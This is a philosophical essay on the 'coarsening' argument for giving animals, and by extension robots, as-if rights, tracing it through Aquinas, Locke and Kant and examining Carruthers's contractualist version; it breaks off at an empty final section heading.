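# Treating beings as if they had rights: the argument from human character and its critics

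## What it means to treat a being as if it had rights

Some philosophers hold that people should treat certain beings as if they had rights, even though they in fact have none. These philosophers argue that cruelty to such a being coarsens a person's character, and that other people, who do have rights, suffer as a result. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known form of the argument, about animals, in the eighteenth century, and recent writers have extended it to robots and chatbots. The argument has no settled name, but "the coarsening argument" describes it well enough.

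Kant gives the example of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Suppose that the dog belongs to him, that the shot is clean, and that nobody else sees or hears it. Kant thought that the man acts wrongly but does not wrong the dog, because a dog "cannot judge". In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes, the man instead "damages in himself that humanity which it is his duty to show towards mankind". Whether this position is coherent is a hard question, and even stating it properly takes a few definitions.

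### Rights, moral status and duties

The rights at stake here are claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), following the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, defines claims in terms of duties, so that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A child has a claim against abuse, which holds against everyone and doesn't depend on any agreement. In both cases the duty is owed to a particular person, who has grounds for complaint if it isn't met. Moral rights rest on moral reasons, while legal rights come from a society's laws. The dispute about the dog is mainly about moral rights, though it soon raises legal questions.

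*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On most views, this means that others can wrong it. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total welfare it produces, don't need the idea of wronging anyone. For them, a being has moral status if its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Moral status is broader than having rights. Someone may think that a dog's pain matters for the dog's own sake and still deny that the dog has a right to live out its old age. People who rely on the coarsening argument usually deny that the dog has either moral status or rights. Their view is the relevant one here, because anyone who grants that the dog's pain counts already has a reason not to beat it.

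A duty is direct if the agent owes it to the being that the act affects, and indirect if it concerns that being but the agent owes it to somebody else or to himself. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, illustrates the indirect kind with a neighbour who kicks a family's dog. On an indirect view, the neighbour wrongs the family by upsetting them or damaging their property, but he no more wrongs the dog than he would wrong the family's car by smashing its windshield. Regan rejects such views, which he says leave people with duties "regarding" animals but none "to" them. Baranzke (2014), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, points out that Kant makes the same distinction in German between *Pflichten gegen* (duties towards) and *Pflichten in Ansehung von* (duties with regard to).

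An indirect duty can be a serious one, because "indirect" describes only to whom the agent owes the duty. A man could have a very serious duty not to shoot his dog without owing that duty to the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status also cautions that the wrongness of an act, or the strength of the reasons against it, does not by itself show that the being concerned has any particular moral status.

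### As-if rights

An as-if right is a protection that people give to a being that they think has no claim to it, for the sake of others who do have claims. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, calls such protections "indirect rights". He uses "right" broadly, for any protection or assurance that a community gives by law or by a well-established social norm. An indirect right can therefore be a legal right that a court could enforce, even though the protected being has no moral claim to it.

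Suppose a village forbids its shepherds to shoot old dogs. If the dogs have a right to live, the shepherds owe it to the dogs not to shoot them, and the ban rests on some fact about dogs, perhaps that they can suffer or that they have lives of their own to lose. If the dogs have only an as-if right, the shepherds owe this restraint to their neighbours or to themselves, and the ban rests on a fact about shepherds. The rule might read the same in both cases, and a visitor watching the village could not tell which kind of protection the dogs had.

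Suppose solid evidence showed that shooting old dogs leaves shepherds exactly as gentle as they were before. The dogs' as-if right would then lose its point, at least if the worry was about how shepherds go on to treat people. The same evidence would not weaken a moral right, just as a stranger's right against assault doesn't depend on whether assault is bad for the attacker's character. A moral right can give way because its holder waives it or a very great need overrides it, and even then, according to the entry on moral status, something remains to regret. When an as-if right lapses because the danger to people has gone, there is nothing to regret on the dog's account.

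Removing the beings themselves would also protect human character. Flattery makes this point about robots. If the aim is to protect people from the effects of abusing machines that look sentient, manufacturers could avoid making such machines. He thinks supporters of the argument should prefer this by default.

Coarsening is only one possible ground for an as-if right. The entry on moral status collects other grounds that philosophers have proposed for protecting human beings who, on some theories, lack full moral status. One is that a society needs a simple test of status that is hard to misread, such as being human. If people could set the threshold themselves, some would set it too high and mistreat vulnerable people who have full status. Another, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, is that permitting infanticide would deprive would-be adoptive parents of children. Like the coarsening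 argument, these arguments protect a being for someone else's sake. But they do not depend on how cruelty affects the cruel person, so objections to the psychology of coarsening do not affect them.

### The argument in steps

Flattery sets out the argument for animals and then for robots that look and behave as if they were sentient. With the kind of being left open, it goes like this:

1. If we regularly treat these beings badly, we become more likely to treat human beings badly.
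2. We ought to avoid whatever makes us more likely to treat human beings badly.
3. So we ought to avoid treating these beings badly.

Step 1 is the psychological claim that treating one kind of being badly leads a person to treat another kind badly, an effect that may be called spillover. Flattery finds this plausible but does not claim to prove it, and he means it to hold for most people, not everyone. Step 2 is a moral claim, which he takes to express a prima facie obligation, meaning one that stronger reasons can outweigh. Without that qualification, it would forbid too much. For example, heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as policing probably make some people harsher, but hardly anyone wants to ban policing.

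Flattery uses "badly" for treatment that *would* be morally wrong if the beings had moral status, since beings without moral status cannot be wronged. To apply the argument to the old dog, then, one has to ask what the man would owe the dog if it had moral status, and then whether ignoring that would make him worse towards people. The answers need not match. Beating the dog would be wrong if it had moral status, and it is easy to believe that a man who gets used to its yelping would get used to people's cries too. Killing it painlessly might also be wrong if it had moral status, but it is less clear how that would make him harsher towards people. The argument therefore supports as-if rights only against treatment that makes people behave worse towards each other, which may be why Flattery writes of treating animals "in some ways" as if they had status.

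The steps also do not fully match Kant's example. Step 1 concerns what people do regularly, but this man has one dog and shoots it once. Read strictly, the argument counts only against a habit of such acts. The natural reply is that habits are made of single acts, each of which makes the next a little easier. That may well be true, but it is a further empirical claim, and it is not obvious for one shot fired by an otherwise gentle man.

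Moral status does not appear in the three steps, so someone who believes that dogs have rights can accept them all and treat the conclusion as an extra reason for kindness. The argument gets its point from a further assumption, that the beings have no moral status of their own and so the ordinary reason for treating them well is missing. Authors base this assumption on different accounts of moral status. Kant granted that dogs feel pain but denied them moral status because they lack rational autonomy, the capacity to govern themselves by reason. The writers on robots whom Flattery defends mostly tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and assume that robots are not sentient.

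The steps Flattery gives make up the *causal version* of the argument, on which the act is wrong because it makes later wrongs to people more likely. Two other versions reach the same conclusion. On the *duty-to-self version*, the act is wrong because it breaches the agent's duty to himself to preserve and improve his own moral character. On the *expressive version*, the act is wrong because it shows bad character, whether or not anything follows from it. Peter Carruthers, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, holds that acts such as torturing a cat for fun "betray an indifference to suffering".

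Asking whether the act would still be wrong if the agent never met another person separates the causal version from the other two. If the man and his dog are on an island that no ship will ever reach, then on the causal version the shooting is no longer wrong, because there is nobody left for him to mistreat. On the duty-to-self version it can still be wrong, because he still has his own character to look after, though this answer is weaker if kindly feelings are worth keeping only for their use in dealing with people. On the expressive version it is wrong if it shows callousness, whether or not anyone else is there. The last two versions can differ over a man already so hardened that one more shot changes nothing in him, since the shooting still shows what he is like but it is doubtful that it makes him any worse.

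A less exotic case comes from The Philosopher's *Animals, Property and Personhood*. John secretly tortures animals in his basement but treats other human beings with great respect. Most people, the essay claims, would think he violates an obligation to the animals. A defender of the causal version cannot appeal to such an obligation, so she must either make the psychological prediction that John's good conduct towards people will not last or accept that he does nothing wrong. The expressive version lets her condemn John without that prediction, although she still has to deny that he wrongs the animals.

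### Property, offence and uncertainty

In ordinary life, several reasons for protecting a being apply at once. Someone who kicks a stranger's dog in the street damages property, upsets passers-by, and may also be hardening himself. The case of the man with the old dog is a cleaner test because it involves no damage to another person's property and no upset passers-by.

Property rights explain why people may not harm one another's animals, but they don't limit what an owner does to his own. Flattery makes the comparison with cars. The law forbids a man to smash his neighbour's car windows but lets him smash his own. A protection based on the coarsening argument would cover a robot even against its legal owner, much as animal cruelty laws already restrain people who own the animal. It could also fully protect a stray, which property rights would not protect at all because it has no owner.

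People take offence at an act only if they know about it and care about what it harms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an old tree in a town square, which a person may not destroy for fun because many people care about it. Protection based on offence therefore depends on how many people care, and it doesn't cover what John does secretly in his basement, since nobody takes offence at it. Regan makes a similar objection to theories that base duties regarding animals on human affection: the duties are firm for pets and whales but weak or almost absent for farm animals and laboratory rats, about which fewer people care. If cruelty coarsens people at all, it does so even when they act in private or abuse animals that nobody loves.

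Uncertainty is the reason most easily confused with coarsening, because both lead people to be gentle with beings that may have no moral status. Someone who is unsure whether a crab can suffer may decide not to boil it alive. She holds back for the crab's sake, because boiling it alive would wrong it if crabs can suffer. She would lose that reason if she learned that they feel nothing. The coarsening argument does not depend on such doubt. Kant was not unsure about the moral status of dogs when he made it, and a person could be certain that a machine feels nothing and still worry about what smashing it does to the person who smashes it. The two reasons also call for different research. Resolving the doubt about crabs requires studying their nerves and behaviour, while testing for coarsening requires studying the people who handle them.

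## Kant and earlier writers on cruelty to animals

Thomas Aquinas used the coarsening argument in the thirteenth century to explain some laws in the Bible, and in the 1690s John Locke offered parents a version of it as practical advice. Kant later built it into a theory of duty in two places, and his reason for condemning cruelty differs slightly between them.

### Aquinas and Locke

In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that God cares for rational creatures for their own sake and for all other creatures for the sake of the rational ones. He thinks that animals, unlike rational creatures, do not control their own acts, and so resemble instruments, which people value only for their use. He compares the universe to an army. The purpose of an army is victory, which the soldiers win by fighting, so the people who look after the horses are there only for the soldiers' sake. Likewise,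 the purpose of the universe is God, and only rational creatures can reach him, by knowing and loving him. Aquinas concludes that people may kill animals, or use them in any other way, "without any injustice".

Aquinas then had to explain why, if no use of an animal is unjust, some biblical laws seem to protect animals. Deuteronomy, for example, forbids killing a mother bird together with her young. He suggests that people who practise cruelty on animals might go on to do the same to human beings, that harm to an animal may cost some person money, or that the law may have a symbolic meaning. He doesn't rank these explanations. According to the Catholic reference site New Advent, he elsewhere says that God recommends kindness to animals in order to dispose people to pity. Aquinas offers no evidence that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, but perhaps he needed none, because a possible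 danger is enough to explain why God might have made a law.

Locke observes in section 116 of *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* that children who get hold of young birds or butterflies tend to treat them roughly and seem to enjoy it. He thinks this habit will "by degrees, harden their minds even towards men", and he mentions in support that butchers may not sit on juries in trials of life and death. He recommends training the opposite habit, and praises a mother who let her daughters have dogs, squirrels or birds whenever they asked, but scolded them, and often took the animal away, if they neglected it. In the next section he gives a similar warning about children who bully servants.

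Locke also thinks that children learn cruelty and aren't born with it. He says that adults teach them to hit and to laugh when someone gets hurt, and that history books honour conquerors, whom he calls "the great butchers of mankind". This is a problem for his own warning. If children learn cruelty from the way people treat each other, a boy's roughness with birds may be only an early sign of what he has learned, and he might grow up just as hard even if he never went near a bird.

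Locke's advice to be tender "to all sensible creatures" does not depend on denying that animals have moral status. A reader who thinks that a bird's pain matters for the bird's own sake can accept all of it. Aquinas, however, denies that killing a bird wrongs it, so he has to find another reason for restraint, and Kant is in the same position.

### Why a dog that feels pain has no moral status

Kant's longest discussion of animals is in his *Lectures on Ethics* (1930), an English translation of notes that students took at Königsberg between about 1775 and 1780. The main manuscript contains errors, such as "Argasti" for the painter Hogarth, but the three notebooks used for the edition agree closely, so there is little doubt about the substance. The other main source is section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published in 1797. Baranzke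 points out that this short passage is the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised. Where the two sources differ, the later one is more likely to be his considered view.

Kant's lectures followed a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, who had written of duties towards beings beneath us and beings above us. Kant replied that we have no direct duties to animals, because they are not self-conscious and exist "merely as a means to an end", and that end is man. His argument is close to Aquinas's with most of the theology removed, and it is weak. A guide dog exists because people bred it to lead the blind, but that does not determine whether its pain matters for its own sake.

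The argument of 1797 is better, because it starts from what a duty is. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), and Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, both quote the passage, which goes roughly like this:

1. To have a duty to a being is to be under moral constraint by that being's will.
2. So the being must be a person, and it must be one that we can meet in experience.
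3. Human beings are the only such beings we know of.
4. So human beings have duties only to human beings, including themselves.

The requirement of personhood excludes animals, and the requirement of experience takes care of spirits, Baumgarten's beings above us.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Suppose a man borrows money from his neighbour. Her will constrains him, since she can insist on repayment or let him off. "Will" here means the capacity to act on principles and to choose ends for reasons, rather than just wanting something. Kant calls this capacity "humanity". A dog wants its dinner, but it can't demand dinner as its due or release anyone from the duty to provide it. Kant may be making the same point when he says in the lectures that the dog "cannot judge".

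Cholbi stresses that Kant rejected the Cartesian view of animals as unconscious automata and thought that their lives can go well or badly. But Kant did not think that feeling gives any being moral status, even a human being. In his theory, only a good will is good without qualification, and even a person's happiness is good only if a good will accompanies it. He thinks we owe duties to people because they have reason, not merely because they can enjoy themselves and suffer. A creature that can enjoy and suffer but lacks reason therefore has what Kant calls "relative value", and he classes it as a "thing", his technical term for whatever is not a person. The term covers both dogs and paving stones, although Kant thinks we should treat them very differently.

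Anyone who rejects step 1 can stop the argument there. A newborn baby can't insist on or waive anything either, yet most people think they owe it a good deal. Some modern Kantians revise Kant's moral theory to allow duties to animals, but Sargentis argues in *Kant on our duties regarding animals* that no revision can do this without violating the theory's basic principles.

According to Kant, the many people who believe they owe something to their animals mistake a duty *with regard to* an animal for a duty *to* it. He calls this mistake an "amphiboly", a word he uses in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for confusing an object of pure understanding with an appearance. Broadie and Pybus take him to mean that people treat beings without reason as if they had it. The owner of an old dog can easily make this mistake, because the dog whines and waits at the door, and he feels towards it much as he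 would towards a person to whom he owed something. Kant approves of gratitude to an old dog and rejects only the belief that one owes it to the dog.

### The analogue of humanity

Kant argues in the lectures that a dog, even if it is a thing, calls for kindness in a way that a worn-out boot does not, because animal nature is analogous to human nature. A dog's long and faithful service corresponds to service for which a human servant would deserve a reward. The Collins notes, another student's record of the lectures, contain nearly the same passage. In the translation quoted by the blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), Kant calls the dog's service "an analogue of merit". He concludes that the master should reward the dog and look after it until it dies, and that in doing so the master practises a gratitude he owes to people.

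Broadie and Pybus think Kant likens animals to people only in that animals behave as if they had psychological states that we take to characterise people. His wording suggests a little more, since he speaks of animal acts that "spring from the same principles" as human ones. He also says that the more we observe animals, the more we love them, because we see how they care for their young. Perhaps the same kind of attachment moves a wolf with her cubs and a woman with her child, though only the woman can reflect on it. On either reading, the wolf has no moral status because she lacks reason.

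Using the analogy, one works out how to treat an animal by looking for the human counterpart of what it has done or is going through. The analogy also suggests how habits might carry over, because both cases involve the same feelings. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* argues that someone who values loyalty in people will find it hard to treat something so similar in a dog as worthless, and that if he manages it, there is reason to ask how much he valued loyalty.

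This helps to explain how even a painless shot could harden the man with the old dog. Kant could say that the man is practising ingratitude, because the dog worked for him for years and he shoots it as soon as the work stops. If he weakens anything in himself, it is his readiness to repay people who can no longer be of use to him. Kant offers no evidence that one shot has this effect. The example does fit his theory, although this is harder to see if one takes the argument to be only about pain.

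### Hardness towards people and duties to oneself

Summaries of Kant often conflate his claim that cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people with his claim that it breaches a duty to oneself.

Kant supports the claim about hardness in his lectures, where he says that a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men", while tender feelings towards animals develop humane feelings towards mankind. His main illustration is Hogarth's set of four engravings from 1751, *The Stages of Cruelty*. As Kant describes them, a child pinches the tail of a dog or a cat, a grown man drives his cart over a child, and the series ends in murder. Kant also repeats the point about English juries, and says that they exclude doctors as well as butchers because both are used to the sight of death.

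This evidence is weak. Hogarth made his story up, and the rule about juries, if it existed, would show only what English lawmakers believed. The inclusion of doctors also weakens the example, because doctors are not cruel. If their work hardens them, the cause is familiarity with death, which would put a gentle farmer who slaughters his own pigs at risk as well as a man who torments them.

In section 17 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that violent and cruel treatment of animals is opposed to "a human being's duty to himself". A man who treats animals this way comes to feel less for their suffering, and he gradually loses a natural sympathy that helps him to act well towards people. Other people come into the argument only to explain why this sympathy is worth keeping, and the duty to preserve it is one he owes to himself. The course page *Criticism* reprints the section in Mary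 Gregor's translation, along with Schopenhauer's verdict that such views are "revolting and abominable".

A caretaker's duty to keep the fire extinguishers charged is similar. He breaches it by letting them run down, even if no fire breaks out, but he would have no such duty if extinguishers were useless against fires. Likewise, a man can breach his duty to himself by letting his sympathy wither, even if he never goes on to hurt anyone, but only if sympathy generally helps people treat each other well.

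Both versions assume that cruelty to animals dulls sympathy, and both would fail if it did not. The causal version also requires that losing sympathy make a person more likely to mistreat other people. The duty-to-self version instead requires that sympathy be useful in general, and it makes no prediction about what a particular person will do. If researchers found that people who are cruel to animals treat other people well, a defender of the duty-to-self version could still reply that these people have lost something they ought to have kept, though the reply would be less convincing if the loss never seemed to matter.

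Readers merge the two claims partly because of Kant's sentence about the man and his dog. In Louis Infield's translation of the lectures, the man damages "in himself that humanity" which he has a duty to show towards mankind. This sounds like a duty to oneself, especially since "humanity" is Kant's technical word for rational nature. In the clearer translation of the Collins notes in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals*, the man damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he ought to exercise because of his duties to mankind. He therefore owes the duty to others, even though the damage is in himself. Broadie and Pybus also read the lectures this way, and find the duty to oneself in the later book.

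Broadie and Pybus add that, in Kant's system, whoever breaches a duty to another person also breaches a duty to himself, because he fails to do justice to his own rational nature. The reverse does not hold, since a person might, for instance, commit suicide without using anybody else merely as a means. If that is right, Kant could have rested his whole case on the duty to oneself, though Broadie and Pybus think he never saw this. They also object that facts about human psychology cannot ground a duty in a theory that derives duties from reason alone.

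Kant treats sympathy as a help to virtue, though he says in the same lectures that a kind heart is not itself virtue, since virtue is good conduct on principle and a kind heart agrees with the moral law only by instinct. Cholbi traces the rules about animals to the duty of moral self-perfection, and quotes Kant's view that we have an indirect duty to "cultivate the compassionate natural (aesthetic) feelings in us". According to *Kant on Our Duty to Animals*, the general principle is that anyone who has a duty also has some duty to do what prepares him to carry it out.

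That principle seems right, but it supports some of Kant's rules more than others. It counts strongly against cruelty, which on his account destroys a capacity that people need. It gives a weaker reason for positive kindness to animals, because people can practise sympathy in other ways. A man who spends his evenings nursing sick neighbours is presumably maintaining his sympathy already, and it isn't clear why he would also need to keep an old dog.

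### What Kant permits and forbids

The rules Kant draws from all this are surprisingly strict for someone who classes animals as things. People may kill animals, but only quickly and without pain. They may put animals to work, but not beyond what the animals can bear, so overloading a carthorse would clearly break the rule. Kant adds that human beings must submit to work on the same terms.

Kant seems to have become stricter about experiments. In the lectures he says that vivisectionists, who experiment on living animals, "certainly act cruelly", but that they can justify it because their aim is praiseworthy and animals are man's instruments. In 1797 he says that we should abhor agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when the same end could be achieved without them. This doesn't rule out a painful experiment that serves medicine and has no substitute. He doesn't say whether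 an experiment that serves only curiosity is acceptable when it has no substitute.

In the lectures, Kant rules out cruelty for sport entirely, since it has no such excuse. Cholbi takes this to cover killing merely for sport, but the word in the English text is "cruelty", so it is less certain that Kant would condemn a hunter who shoots cleanly. Kant also praises the philosopher Leibniz, who studied a tiny worm and then put it back on the tree with its leaf to keep it from harm. In Kant's view, Leibniz owed the worm nothing, but a humane man would have been sorry to destroy it for no reason.

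Kant is most generous toward old working animals. He says that an owner who turns out his ass or his dog because it can no longer earn its keep "manifests a small mind", and in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he wants people to feel gratitude to an old horse or dog as if it were a member of the household. This goes beyond a ban on cruelty, since the owner would have to spend money on an animal that brings him nothing.

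It also explains how Kant can allow a farmer to slaughter a healthy pig but condemn a man for shooting a worn-out dog. Both animals may die without pain, but only the dog has served, so only killing the dog shows ingratitude. The drawback is that an animal's protection then depends partly on what it has done for people. Kant's rules give a stray that never worked for anyone a good as-if claim to a painless death, but they don't clearly require anyone to let it live.

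The permission to slaughter is also hard to reconcile with what Kant says about juries. He believes that the trade hardens butchers, even though a good butcher kills quickly and does nothing Kant forbids. If he is right, a society that eats meat needs some of its members to do work that damages the feelings his rules are meant to protect, and he does not explain why it may ask this of them.

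## Acts that are wrong because of the character they show

Both of Kant's claims depend on what cruelty does to the cruel person. The philosopher Peter Carruthers tries to do without that assumption. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he defends a moral theory on which animals have no rights, using the expressive version of the coarsening argument, which condemns an act for the character it shows. He accepts that it would count against his theory if the theory implied that there is nothing wrong with torturing a cat.

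### Why contractualism gives animals no rights

Contractualism holds that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another. The agreement is hypothetical, and contractualists differ on the conditions under which it should be made. John Rawls imagines self-interested people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own talents, tastes or place in society. Thomas Scanlon lets people know who they are, and asks which rules none of them could reasonably reject if they all wanted to reach a free agreement.

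In a later essay also called *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers defines a rational agent as a creature that can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about the advantages and disadvantages of everyone adopting them. He believes no animal meets this standard, not even a chimpanzee. He accepts that animals have many mental states, including beliefs, desires, pain and fear.

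The book's fifth chapter, *Contractualism and Animals*, argues that animals get no direct rights on either Rawls's or Scanlon's version of contractualism. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the choosers look after their own interests and know that they are rational agents, so they have no reason to give rights to anything else. On Scanlon's version, animal lovers can't reject a rule that ignores animals just because they care deeply about them. Other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress or worship, and if strong feeling were enough, every rule could be rejected.

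One could repair this by appointing some of the choosers to speak for animals. Carruthers replies that nobody would appoint them without already believing that animals deserve protection, which is what the contract was meant to settle. Regan proposed instead that the choosers should not know their own species. Carruthers answers that human beings constructed morality so that they could live together, and that contractualism stops making sense if the choosers forget this. That may be right about contractualism, but it gives Regan no reason to be a contractualist. Boonin-Vail (1994) points out in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* that Rawls himself did not claim that the idea of a contract could tell us how to treat animals.

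### Astrid, Jane and the cat

Carruthers makes his case for judging acts by character in the seventh chapter, *Contractualism and Character*. He begins with Astrid, an astronaut on an irreversible course out of the solar system with her grandfather and her cat. The grandfather dies, and out of boredom Astrid cuts up his corpse and feeds it to the cat. He had often told her that he didn't care what happened to his body, and nobody else will ever find out. Carruthers thinks her act is obviously wrong, and that only her character can explain why, since she harms nobody and violates no rights. He infers that she must either hate her grandfather or lack any attachment to humanity. In the later essay he adds a version in which the dead man is a hired servant, in case ideas about family duty are influencing the reader's judgement.

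He explains the link between corpses and character by treating a corpse as an image of the dead person, so that an attack on it is a symbolic attack on the person. What counts as an attack depends on custom, since some peoples bury their dead and others burn or eat them. It also depends on motive, so if Astrid were adrift on a life-raft and used the flesh as fish bait, she would show no disrespect, because her life would be at stake.

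A sceptic could say that Astrid merely disgusts us, but Carruthers's second case is more ordinary. Jane, a doctor at a medical conference, is sitting in a cubicle in the hotel bar when she sees a man collapse with what looks like a heart attack. Out of laziness, she stays where she is. She knows that the other cubicles are full of doctors, and some of them soon reach him. She does no harm, and the man had no claim on her in particular, but most people would still think badly of her. Carruthers takes this to show that we often judge acts by the character behind them. A migraine or a twisted ankle might excuse Jane, because then staying put would not show a lack of concern.

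Jane's case is a less clear example than Astrid's. If every doctor in the bar had reasoned as she did, nobody would have got up, so one could say that she acted on a bad rule, without appealing to her character.

In the third case, Astrid gets bored again and uses her cat as a dart-board. Nobody will ever know or be upset. Carruthers says that she acts wrongly because she acts cruelly, and he offers this as the same kind of explanation as before. But the man in the bar has moral status, and the corpse is an image of someone who had it, while the cat, according to Carruthers, has none and represents nobody. To extend the explanation to the cat, he must also claim that indifference to a cat's pain is the same fault as indifference to a person's. He makes this claim in the later essay, writing that there must be "a single vice of cruelty" that people can show towards either group.

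This is still a claim about psychology, but a weaker one than spillover, because Carruthers needs only a common disposition behind cruelty to animals and cruelty to people. A boy's roughness with birds might be only a sign of what he had already learned, which was a problem for Locke but is enough for Carruthers. His evidence is thin, though. He reports that an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, a British charity, told him the charity had plenty of evidence that people who are cruel to animals are also likely to be cruel to human beings.

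### Why rational agents would care about character

Carruthers argues that self-interested agents drawing up rules will want others to develop the character traits that make them likely to keep those rules, because people rarely work out what to do from rules. They act from habit or on the spur of the moment, and their settled dispositions then determine what they do. Even stopping to think can take courage. In his example, someone in a house with a bomb that will go off in five minutes has to stay calm enough to see that carrying the bomb into the garden would be better than running there without it.

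Kindness needs a separate argument, since a society could forbid killing and stealing without requiring anyone to help anyone. The agents would want more than that, because each of them will need help sooner or later. But they can't require everyone to help each person in need. If somebody stole Carruthers's wallet and everyone gave him the bus fare home, he would receive far more than he needed. They can't always divide the help into small shares either, since some kinds of help, such as jump-starting a car, can't be divided. And if they made help a right, they would have to say who in particular owed it. Carruthers concludes that they would agree that everyone should develop a general readiness to help when they can do so without comparable sacrifice. This is also his best answer to the doubt about Jane. If no workable rule requires Jane in particular to get up, the agents can fault her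 only for lacking that readiness.

An act can therefore be wrong even if it will never affect any person. The agents consider how useful kindness is when they decide what sort of people to become. Once they have agreed, each person has a duty to become that sort of person, and that duty still holds if she moves somewhere her kindness is of no use. On this view, Astrid has failed to do her "fair share". On the causal version, by contrast, neither her game of darts nor shooting the dog on the desert island is wrong.

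Still, if Astrid's duty was to become a kind person, she presumably broke it during the years in which she failed to become one. The game of darts reveals that failure, but revealing a fault isn't always wrong. If she had written truthfully in her diary that she would enjoy hurting the cat, the entry would have revealed her cruelty just as well, but writing it would not have been cruel. So for an act to be wrong because of the character it shows, it has to come from the bad trait, as throwing the darts does, and not just be evidence of it. Carruthers can say this, since he holds that the agents would agree to blame people for acts that manifest traits they have a duty not to have. He sometimes adds that such acts also sustain the trait, but he doesn't need that claim to condemn Astrid.

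### Acting for the animal's sake

Carruthers distinguishes a good person's motive from the justification for valuing that motive. A good driver who hears a dog howling by the roadside feels sympathy at once and stops for the dog's sake, but this sympathy is a virtue because it makes people treat each other well. Critics sometimes accuse Kant of thinking that people who are kind to animals are practising for kindness to human beings. Hardly anyone helps an injured dog for that reason, and Carruthers thinks the accusation misrepresents Kant and would misrepresent Carruthers's own view too.

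In the later essay he makes the same distinction about generosity. Self-interested agents would want everyone to be generous, because each stands to gain. But a generous person acts out of a desire to help someone she sees is in need, not out of self-interest.

Carruthers also uses the distinction to explain why so many people believe that animals have moral status. A kind person acts for the animal's sake and later easily concludes that she owed it to the animal. He calls this an illusion, much as Kant called it an amphiboly. He is right that people can care about something for its own sake without thinking that it has claims. Some people, as he mentions, care deeply about old buildings but don't believe that buildings have rights. But nobody protects a building to spare it pain. The driver stops because the dog is suffering, and she would be surprised to learn that this suffering gives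 her no moral reason except through its connection with how people treat each other.

Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers cannot keep the two levels apart without undermining his own account of the moral status of babies. Carruthers gives moral status to babies and other human beings who are not rational agents because rational agents would have good reason to adopt principles that give it to them. He denies that there is any further question whether babies *really* merit it. But on his account, rational agents would also have good reason to encourage people to treat animals as mattering for their own sake. By the same reasoning, either animals have moral status too, or the moral status of babies is also only a useful illusion.

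Carruthers could reply that the agents give babies rights but only encourage a feeling toward animals, and that a person can have this feeling, and act for a dog's sake, without believing that the dog has rights. This is a fair reply, but it requires the agents to encourage a feeling that, as Carruthers admits, easily leads people to what he considers a false belief.

### Cruel to animals, kind to people

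John, who tortures animals in his basement but treats people with great respect, is a harder case for Carruthers than Astrid is. If John's kindness to people is completely reliable, it is not obvious what fault his cruelty shows.

Carruthers believes that people can keep their attitudes to human and animal pain separate. Animals look and behave very differently from us, and he says that the most brutal butcher may be a loving parent and a sympathetic friend. He therefore declines to condemn workers on factory farms, and concludes that there is "no direct moral objection" to people who manage to keep the two attitudes separate. This leaves room for an indirect objection, and he does hold that in our culture it is wrong to hurt animals for trivial reasons or for sadistic pleasure. But an indirect objection has to find a fault that matters in dealings with people, and someone who keeps the two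 attitudes separate has no such fault.

The appeal to a fair share doesn't help here. Astrid lacks the sympathy she had a duty to develop, and merely has no occasion to hurt anyone. John has developed the sympathy for people that the agents wanted, and lacks only sympathy for animals, which Carruthers calls a side-effect of the general attitude.

One reply is that John almost certainly doesn't exist. In Western societies people treat pets as honorary human beings, and many children first hear the word "cruel" when a parent tells them not to pull out the cat's whiskers. Someone who grew up with this and still tortures cats has probably failed to learn something that also matters for how he treats people. The reply is stronger because John enjoys the pain. A farm worker may stop noticing how animals suffer and still treat his neighbours just as well, but it is harder to believe that someone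 could enjoy the suffering of cats and not that of people. Still, this only gives us grounds to suspect John of a fault, and the suspicion is mistaken if he really is as kind as he seems.

A better reply is that the agents choose traits for everybody in advance. They must settle on a way of bringing up children without adjusting it for the rare child who would turn out kind to people anyway. Where parents teach kindness partly through animals, everyone has a duty to learn it in that form, and John has broken this duty even though nothing came of it. Carruthers doesn't offer this defence for a case like John's, but it fits what he says about Astrid. It also fits his later essay, which places Western attitudes to animals in "the conventional content of our morality". He compares conventional rules with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which a person can break even when the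 road is empty.

John's offence then looks too much like a traffic offence, which is wrong only because of a convention. Carruthers accepts that the same act might show no cruelty in a culture without pets, where people strangle dogs slowly because they think it improves the meat. Conventions can also change. In the book he asks whether our culture already links animals and people too closely, and he argues that concern for animals distracts us from human need. If a society raised children who were kind to people but felt nothing for animals, it is hard to see what he could say it had lost.

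Carruthers considers a comparison with white racists who ignore the suffering of black people but treat other whites impeccably. Nobody thinks their good behaviour towards whites excuses them. He answers that the racist ignores people who have moral status, while someone like John ignores only beings that lack it. That is a good answer given his theory, but it means that the racist's fault lies in ignoring people's claims, whatever else his character is like, and on that theory John ignores no claims. Anyone who feels that John's fault resembles the racist's therefore has some reason to doubt that the animals have no claims.

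### What Carruthers changed

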